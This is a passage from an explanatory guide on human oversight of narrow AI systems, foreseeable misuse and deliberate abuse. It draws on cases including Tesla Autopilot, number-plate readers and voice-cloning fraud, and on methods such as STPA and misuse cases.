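Some people notice an error but don't act on it because they could be penalised for doing so. For example, some American doctors follow NarxCare's opioid-risk scores for fear of losing their licences. Hoffmann reports that prescriptions have fallen overall. Training would not help these doctors much, because the penalty would remain. Before release, a deployer should compare the consequences staff face for wrongly overruling the system with those for wrongly following it. If staff are blamed only for wrongly overruling it, most will follow it.

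The British voice checks on English tests had a different weakness. Two ETS reviewers listened to each recording that the software had marked as suspicious, but a second reviewer adds little protection if both start from the same suggestion. Hoffmann reports that the reviewers classed every test they did not declare invalid as questionable, so they fully cleared nobody.

A reviewer who heard one recording at a time also could not easily tell that the software was marking nearly all of them, so somebody had to look at the totals. Similarly, a nurse who sees a few false alarms from a sepsis alert cannot work out how many patients the system misses across the hospital. A deployer therefore needs one person to check individual cases and another to check the overall pattern.

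### Whether people lose the skill to check

A person who relies on a system for long enough may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible growths as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a study at four Polish centres that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

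All 19 doctors were experienced, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But they did not assign examinations at random, so changes in the patients, the season or the workload could explain some of the drop. Doctors may also have chosen to use the AI for certain patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

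| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was not clearly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, and some of these doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors did not improve with the AI, and their rate showed no measurable decline after they stopped using it.

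The two studies do not really contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people no longer have the software. The Polish study also included small adenomas, while the Norwegian one excluded small polyps.

The Norwegian study found no loss of skill, but it does not rule one out. For experienced doctors, the margin of error would allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The evidence is too weak to show that AI generally erodes skill, but it is strong enough to justify checking. A hospital can do this by having staff handle some cases without the software and tracking the results, which also prepares them for software failures.

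### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to decide before they see the output has the best support. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately, and decided more accurately, when they formed their own view first. But everyone in the West Point comparison answered before seeing the advice, and some still changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

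Even without a suspect, a detective can write down what must be true of the culprit before running a face search. In Dillon's case, the list would have said that the culprit was a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach and had certain physical features. The detective could then check each candidate the search returns against the list before showing anyone a photograph.

Explaining a system's answers to the people who use them has had mixed results. Developers often add a note or a coloured picture to explain an answer. Many of these explanations are approximations that a separate program produces afterwards, and different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same output. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and Hoffmann notes that explanations have sometimes made bias worse. A deployer should prefer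 information that helps staff check the answer, such as the blood result behind an alert or a list of the cases the system tends to miss.

General training in AI is no more certain to work. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI distrusted it too much and made worse decisions as a result.

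A deployer can plant errors by deliberately showing staff a wrong output to see whether they catch it. Planted errors work as a measurement, as the mammogram experiment and the trial with trained doctors show, but there is much less evidence that they make people more careful in daily work. Planted errors could also hurt someone if a false result reached a real patient or suspect, so a deployer should use invented cases or reveal the error before anyone can act on it.

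Override records show how often staff reject the output and why. Sánchez proposes studying them as a safety measure, but nobody has yet shown that they predict harm. A low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. The records are more useful when the deployer later finds out whether the system or the staff member was right, and compares the errors staff caught with the ones they missed.

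On current evidence, a deployer should have people record their own view before they see the output, and make it easy for them to check and reject it. The deployer can then test whether this works by planting errors and reviewing records of overrides.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

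A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can set this rule aside for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a wrong match does the most damage.

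The most important word in that rule is "separately", because two officers who look at the same ranked list in turn could easily repeat the failure at ETS. The second officer should work from the original evidence without knowing which candidate the first one chose. Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, so deployers who want to know whether oversight is effective have to test it.

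### Testing people and software together

The simplest test uses staged cases with known answers. A police force could photograph volunteers with an ordinary security camera and run face recognition searches with half the volunteers missing from the database. Officers would get the candidate list along with other evidence, some of which rules out the top candidate. The force would count how often officers asked for a warrant against an innocent person and how often they missed a volunteer who was in the database.

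The officers should work under normal time pressure, and some should do the same cases without the software so that the force can tell whether it helps. The force should also set the pass mark in advance and run enough cases. If officers make no wrongful request in 30 staged searches, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 searches without one, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%.

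Staged cases cannot show how people change over months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Many trials switch the advice on for some cases and off for others. A doctor who has come to depend on the software may do worse without it, which would make the software look more helpful than it is.

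Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people at random to different schedules instead. Some always have the software and some never do. Others start using it on different dates, or begin with it and lose it on different dates. Suppose a hospital runs such a trial and compares the groups after three months:

| Staff | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the software | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 80% |
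| Have used it for three months | 76% |
| Have just lost it after three months | 66% |

The immediate benefit is 10 percentage points (80 − 70), but staff do 4 points worse once they grow used to the software (76 − 80), so the lasting benefit is 6 points (76 − 70). People who lose the software do 4 points worse than those who never had it (66 − 70), which suggests they have lost skill. A short trial would have shown only the 10-point gain. The hospital might still want the software, but it would know to keep staff alert and plan for breakdowns.

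A small clinic will not have enough staff for all these groups. It can still test everyone on staged cases before release, with and without the software, and repeat the test with new cases after a few months. This evidence is weaker because other things may change in the meantime, but it can reveal a serious decline.

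## Foreseeing use beyond the intended purpose

Tests with staff cover the uses that a deployer has planned. Once a system is running, people also use it in places or for tasks that its developer ruled out, or trust it more than the developer said they should. Most of them mean no harm. A driver may notice that the car seems to manage without him, or a police force may find that cameras bought to trace stolen cars can also trace people. Much of this behaviour is predictable, so it matters who has to predict it and what they must then do.

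In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers on how people work with machines, defined the terms the field uses. "Use" means choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or make biased decisions. "Disuse" means neglecting it, commonly because designers set an alarm without accounting for how often the hazard occurs, and people began ignoring it after false alerts. "Abuse" means that designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Uber's decision to leave one operator alone with software that rarely failed fits the definition of abuse.

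"Misuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's sense means over-reliance, which can happen within a system's intended purpose. A nurse who trusts a sepsis alert too much misuses it in this sense, even on the ward it was meant for. A driver who sleeps while a driver-assistance system steers relies on it too much and also uses it outside its intended purpose, which requires somebody to watch the road.

### Who answers for a predictable mistake

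Product-safety standards call behaviour like the driver's "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to covering safety in standards, defines this as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The EU AI Act has a similar definition, which also includes misuse that results from foreseeable interaction with other systems.

If developers were responsible only for intended use, they could write "motorways only" in the manual and blame the user for every crash elsewhere. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Providers must first reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for those that remain. They must also give users information and training, but a warning is a poor substitute for a practical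 change in design. The Act leaves most car safety to separate vehicle laws, but courts elsewhere apply a similar principle. In Florida, one test of a defective product is whether it is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

Developers object that almost any behaviour looks foreseeable once it has caused an injury, and no product can be foolproof. Tesla's driver assistance has tested both arguments more than any other narrow AI system.

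### What regulators found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but the company says it too needs a fully attentive driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), changed its view of who was responsible for drivers' attention. It closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. NHTSA stressed the driver's duty to pay attention and noted a new "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. By 2022 its investigators had found that many drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did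 nothing to avoid the crash. According to Fortune (2022), they wrote that using a vehicle in an unintended manner "does not necessarily preclude a system defect".

The investigation ended in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three patterns.

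| Pattern | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse played an apparent part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency blamed a mismatch between a system that did much of the driving and weak checks on whether anyone was supervising it.

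NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot with sufficient data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autosteer resisted drivers' steering corrections and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control, while competitors used words such as "assist".

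These files are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA says the rate is uncertain because Tesla receives data mainly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. The case against the design is that these drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention check and still were not paying attention.

A small study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, suggests how that happens. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes how researchers followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Quartz reports that between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders to pay attention rose by 26% while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to stop the alerts quickly, and they took their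 hands off the wheel again sooner. About half of the alerts came when a driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Because the check relied on wheel movement, it annoyed some drivers who were holding the wheel and failed to detect that others were looking elsewhere.

### Whether the 2023 recall worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Teslarati, a news site about the company, reports that the update added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not stop drivers from switching Autosteer on where the manual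 said they should not.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But the evidence that it made them safer is much less encouraging. In April 2024 the agency opened a second inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 crashes in updated cars and worrying results in its own early tests. Without mileage figures, these crashes cannot show whether the crash rate rose or fell. But part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, so that part will do least for careless drivers, who need it most.

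Some drivers still defeat the checks. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). A member of Congress then asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the cabin camera covered or with drivers in hats and sunglasses. The videos don't show how common this is, but they can help designers decide what to test the next check against.

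Tesla stopped offering basic Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Aiello, writing in *Inc.*, reports that this allowed Tesla to avoid a 30-day suspension of sales in California, where regulators had alleged that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Regulators are now focusing on Full Self-Driving. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it stepped up another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, over concerns that the software may not warn drivers when visibility is poor.

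### The Benavides verdict and Tesla's defence

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane county road near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour away from highways, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

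The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. McGee's Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a Chevrolet, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. The manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on this road. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use.

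Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether the design and warnings were defective. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her reasoning that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

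In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, that it had warned him repeatedly, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others, and that manufacturers will leave these features out if juries punish them for what reckless drivers do. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake when there was no hazard, and the car behind might hit it.

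Some evidence supports Tesla's argument about causation. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee overrode it. The victims' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Some crashes that look like Autopilot's fault turn out not to be. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

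Tesla's argument about the technology of the time is weaker. The victims' lawyers said the car should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that no comparable car had all of these features in 2019. But General Motors' Super Cruise had offered the first two since 2017. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. The warning about lost lives also depends on partial automation saving lives. IIHS found no safety benefit from partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking, though that result may not hold for Tesla.

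Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, so it did not hold Tesla liable for all the harm reckless drivers cause. The hindsight objection is also hard to sustain, because Tesla had logged 23 strikeouts by McGee.

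### Working through the crash with STPA

A developer or deployer can look for this kind of problem in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In a blog post, sfillingham explains that STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, if nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits.

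The team first lists the losses to avoid, here death and injury. It then names the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system, such as the car approaching an obstacle while neither the driver nor the software is ready to brake. Next, the team maps the control structure, which shows who or what can act on each part of the system and what information they get back.

| Controller | What it can do | What it learns from |
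|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steer, brake, accelerate, switch Autopilot on | The road, the dashboard, warning chimes |
| Autopilot | Steer, hold a speed, sound alerts, lock the driver out | Cameras, radar, force on the steering wheel |
| Tesla | Set the limits on use, update software, write the manual | Records that the cars send back |
| NHTSA | Investigate and seek a recall | Crash reports, its own tests, Tesla's answers |

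Autopilot monitored the driver only through the steering wheel, so it could not detect whether he was looking at the road.

For each action on the map, the team asks how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The team then works out what could cause each unsafe action and turns the answer into a design requirement.

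| Unsafe control action | How it could come about | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver does not brake for a junction | He believes the car will stop, and the wheel sensor cannot tell that he is looking down | Detect where the driver is looking, and warn him while he can still stop |
| Autopilot steers on a county road | The software lets drivers switch it on outside the conditions in the manual | Refuse to switch on there |
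| Autopilot hands back control 1.65 seconds before impact | The software reacts only when the road is about to run out | Hand back control early enough for a distracted driver to respond |
| The lockout ends when the driver shifts into park and back | The software treats this as a new drive and ignores earlier strikeouts | Keep the lockout after a restart, and lengthen it for repeat offenders |

At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 150 feet in 1.65 seconds, so the handover left McGee almost no chance even if he had looked up at once.

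The requirements need the same scrutiny as the original design. If Autosteer cut out whenever a car left the highway, a driver who was not holding the wheel might go off the road, so the software would have to warn him and slow the car first. The victims' experts accepted that a limit on where Autosteer works would not have stopped McGee from speeding. But it would have forced him to steer, which would probably have made it harder to search the floor for a phone.

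The NTSB had identified the right requirements before this crash. After investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, it recommended in 2017 that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla. Tesla did not reply, and says that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

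### How it compares with listing failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the older approach, a team lists each component, the ways it can fail, and the effect and severity of each failure. For McGee's car, the list might include a blinded camera, a stuck brake and a steering-wheel sensor that stops reporting. This is a good way to decide which parts need a backup, but the team is less likely to consider that a working sensor might measure the wrong thing, or that a lockout might work as designed but end too soon.

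The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas write in their handbook on STPA that, in comparisons, it found everything the older methods found and more, but they are its main advocates. In a 2019 comparison, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. That was only one case study, and a careful FMEA team can add a driver's mistakes to its list. Much therefore depends on who does the analysis and whether they know how people really use the product.

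Neither method predicts how often people will do the things it identifies. STPA deliberately excludes probabilities, so a team still needs trials with real users, records of near misses and an estimate of severity to decide what to fix first. A small deployer can do a useful version in an afternoon by drawing the map for its own setting and asking the same questions about each action. For example, a hospital team using a sepsis alert might notice that nurses can mute the software without anyone being told.

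### When an organisation finds a new purpose

McGee broke the rules in his car's manual, but an organisation can extend a system to a new purpose without breaking any rule, because the supplier never set a limit or because the organisation writes its own rules. Automatic number-plate readers are a clear example. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each plate and stores it with the time and place. Police forces and suppliers usually justify the readers as a way to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

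The system stores the movements of everyone who drives past, so it can be used for many other purposes. Flock Safety, a large US supplier, lets police forces search one another's cameras and logs the reason officers give for each search. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported from such logs that local police had run searches for reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration agency, although Flock had no contract with ICE. It also reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, according to the log, had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. Later that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined about 12 million searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

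These logs probably understate the problem, because officers choose their own words and an entry such as "investigation" could cover anything. The logs also cannot show whether a search was wrong, since police may have good reason to look for somebody who committed violence at a protest. But they do show that a town could approve cameras to combat car theft and, through sharing, supply data for purposes its council had never discussed.

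The controls that followed differ in how much they rely on the person searching. Flock began to block searches of cameras in some states when the stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion. This stops an honest officer who does not know the local law, but anyone can get round it by typing a different reason. In August 2025 the company also paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, which it can reverse. A Virginia law in force since July 2025 is firmer. It lists the purposes for which police may use the readers, requires audits and makes forces delete most data after 21 days. Years earlier, New Hampshire had set a much shorter limit of three minutes for plates that match no alert. Deletion that fast also prevents some legitimate searches, such as tracing a car that police learn about the next day, but it is the only one of these controls that works even if people lie about why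 they are searching.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations from the developer, including the duty to assess foreseeable misuse. A buyer can prepare for new uses by asking, before signing, who else would want the system's data or output and what would stop them from getting it. If the only safeguard is a sentence in a policy, the buyer should assume that the new use will happen and decide whether it would still buy the system for that use.

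## Foreseeing deliberate abuse

Deliberate abuse is harder to foresee than a fault because a person who means to harm others will look for a system's weakest point, and will try something else when the developer fixes it. Fraudsters change their methods, for example, so a safeguard that passed its tests last year may fail this year. This differs from misuse by a driver who gets round an attention check, who usually just wants an easier journey.

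Better performance can also make abuse worse. A more lifelike synthetic voice improves an audiobook, but it also helps a fraudster impersonate somebody's son. Average accuracy does not measure this danger, because testers calculate it on ordinary cases and abusers pick unusual ones. For example, antisemitic groups attached the phrase "Jewish baby stroller" to pictures of portable ovens. A test of 10,000 typical image searches would almost certainly have missed the phrase, because hardly anyone had a reason to search for it.

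Outsiders can also attack the system itself, and preventing that is a job for security specialists.

### Tools built to harm

Safeguards only make sense for a product that has an honest use to protect, not for one built to harm. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the product would keep most of its customers if nobody could use it to hurt anyone. A voice-cloning service would still have narrators and film studios as customers, while an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people would lose nearly all of its users.

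Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving fake intimate pictures, overwhelmingly of women and girls. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents surged once apps for making these pictures became easy to find online. This suggests that removing the apps from app stores and search results would help, even though the technique will still exist. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists two American cases under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including fakes. The law does not ban the apps.

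Other harmful designs are much harder to spot. The online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. The search engine would seem to work normally to a shopper, and only someone who compared many rankings or read internal documents could tell that anything was wrong.

### Voice cloning

A voice-cloning service can read any text aloud in a person's voice from less than a minute of recorded speech. Its legitimate uses include narration, dubbing and giving a voice back to people who have lost theirs through illness. Criminals also use it to imitate people their victims trust. Atherton's list includes a $13,000 extortion scam against a Washington man, in which the caller reportedly used a copy of his daughter's voice.

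The best available figures on losses come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre.

| Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| All complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| Investment scams that mention AI | $632 million |
| Fake business emails and payment requests that mention AI | $30 million |
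| "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble | Over $5 million |

On these figures, the best-known use of voice cloning accounts for roughly one dollar in every 4,000 lost. The true share could be much higher, because many victims never report the crime or never learn that the voice was fake. But some may wrongly blame AI after mishearing a stranger's voice in a panic. Cloned voices are also used in investment and business scams, which the FBI does not count separately, so nobody can calculate a total for voice cloning. The report has no comparable AI figures for earlier years, so it cannot show a trend. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, found that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025. This larger figure often appears in the debate, but it covers all such scams, with or without AI.

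ElevenLabs, one of the largest voice-cloning providers, added most of its safeguards after people abused its product. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used it to make hateful imitations of celebrities. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that the company then proposed measures including requiring payment details or full identification before cloning, and manually checking each request. In January 2024, an automated call in a fake version of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that five of the company's 40 staff worked on moderation at the time.

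The company next introduced a list of "no-go voices", including those of politicians running for office, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how reporters still cloned Biden's voice in tests. The protections now listed on ElevenLabs' *Safety* page include blocking celebrity and other high-risk voices, checking for abuse with software and human reviewers, and offering a public tool that detects the company's own audio. Users of its high-fidelity cloning tool must prove that the voice is theirs, and the company says it can trace a recording to the account that made it. It admits that its safeguards sometimes block honest users and miss malicious ones.

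Other providers did less. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reports that four of the products, including ElevenLabs', only asked users to tick a box confirming the speaker's consent. More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleged that one of the six companies, Speechify, still required only an email address to open an account and did not check what its cloned voices said. The testers say it read every script they gave it based on known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. These are one side's allegations, but anyone could repeat the tests.

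### Search ranking and content reporting

The "Jewish baby stroller" campaign worked because Google's image search matched the words in a query to the words beside a picture on a web page. When nobody uses a phrase, there is a "data void", and a handful of planted pages can take the top places. For a common phrase, those pages would rank below thousands of others. More accurate matching would not have helped, since the offensive pictures were the best match for the words. Google could hold back results when very few pages use a phrase, but that would also hide legitimate pages about a rare disease or a small village.

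Content reporting has a similar weakness. Some social media sites automatically remove a post when enough users report it, whether or not it breaks a rule. Hoffmann describes how right-wing trolls coordinated to report posts by TikTok creators from minority groups. Penalties grew as the reports mounted, up to deleting the account, even if TikTok's own review found nothing wrong with the video.

Suppose a site removes any post after 50 reports. If 100,000 people see a harmless post and one in 10,000 reports it by mistake, the site receives ten reports and the post stays up. But 60 people who coordinate in a group chat can get any post removed. The limit is sensible only if people report independently. The site could raise it to 500, which would defeat small groups but leave dangerous posts up for longer. It could also give more weight to users whose past reports were correct, although a patient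 group could build up a good record first.

### Writing misuse cases

*Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, by Sindre and Opdahl, describes a method for finding such weaknesses before release. A use case is a short account of something a user does with a system, such as ordering goods. A misuse case is a sequence of actions that ends in a loss for the organisation or someone else with a stake in it. The person who starts it is called a "mis-actor".

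The team first lists the system's ordinary uses, then the people likely to misuse it and what they want, and works out which normal functions would help them. Sindre and Opdahl advise writing down what must not happen before deciding how to prevent it, so that the team does not settle too early on a familiar safeguard. The team can also record how much the system adds to the means abusers already have, a consideration drawn from Hoffmann's discussion of misuse. If it adds almost nothing, heavy restrictions would burden honest users for little benefit.

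For a voice-cloning service, the result might look like this:

| Mis-actor and goal | Function exploited | What the system adds | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who wants money from a worried parent | Cloning from a short recording | A familiar voice, where the caller once relied on a bad line and panic | Recorded consent from the speaker |
| Campaigner who wants a rival's voters to stay at home | Reading any text in a public figure's voice | A convincing fake without a skilled impressionist | Blocked voices, and records that link audio to an account |
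| Former partner who wants to humiliate someone | Reading any text in a private person's voice | False "evidence" that is more persuasive than a written rumour | Recorded consent, and a fast way to complain |
| Competitor who wants to put a narrator out of work | The complaints form | A way to get an honest customer suspended | Human review before any suspension, and an appeal |

The team can then fill in the details of each row. The fraudster needs a recording of the child, the parent's phone number and a service that accepts the recording without the child's consent. The worst outcome is that the parent sends their savings and never gets them back. Sindre and Opdahl point out that removing any one necessary condition prevents that misuse. The service cannot take recordings off social media or hide phone numbers, but it can refuse recordings of people who have not consented.

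The last row shows that a safeguard can become a tool for abuse, as TikTok's reporting system did. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* (Dashti and Radomirović, 2018) gives the example of a news site that lets its reporters moderate readers' comments to stop trolls. A dishonest reporter could then delete criticism, so the site might forbid reporters from moderating comments on their own articles. The paper recommends reviewing the list each time the team adds a safeguard.

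They also warn against entries that are not specific to the system. "A hacker steals the database" applies to almost any product, so the team learns little about its own. Taking one function and following its logic is more productive. For example, if a political party's website refuses to register the same email address twice, anyone can enter a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person has an account.

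Some evidence suggests that the method is practical. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* found that a commercial software team thought it easy to learn and use, though that was only one team. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* tested it against attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways of reaching it. Practitioners tended to find more threats with attack trees, but misuse cases led them to more of the threats that arise early in development, when the design is still easy to change. A team with time for both should probably start with misuse cases. With either method, the team will miss abuses that nobody in the room can imagine, so inviting people whom trolls or fraudsters have already targeted is worthwhile.

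### What each safeguard achieves

Most of the evidence on voice-cloning safeguards concerns whether testers could get past them. It is much harder to measure whether the safeguards led to fewer people losing money.

| Safeguard | What is known about it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | A tick box is no barrier. NBC Miami reports that one company's recorded consent statement was somewhat effective | A minute's work for most people, but it can exclude those who have already lost their speech |
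| Identity check | It makes abusers easier to trace, but its effect on fraud is unclear | Less privacy, and no access for people without a bank card or papers |
| Blocked voices | 404 Media got past ElevenLabs' block | Satirists lose material, and people who sound like a celebrity may have trouble |
| Logging | ElevenLabs found and banned the account behind the Biden recording, but only after the calls | The company keeps a record of what people make |
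| Rate limit | It slows mass production, but a scam call needs only one recording | Delays for publishers with long books |
| Restricted access | It works best when few people need the tool and the developer can check them | Small firms and newcomers may have to wait or go without |
| Not releasing | It prevents abuse of that product, but another company may sell a similar one | Everyone loses the benefits |

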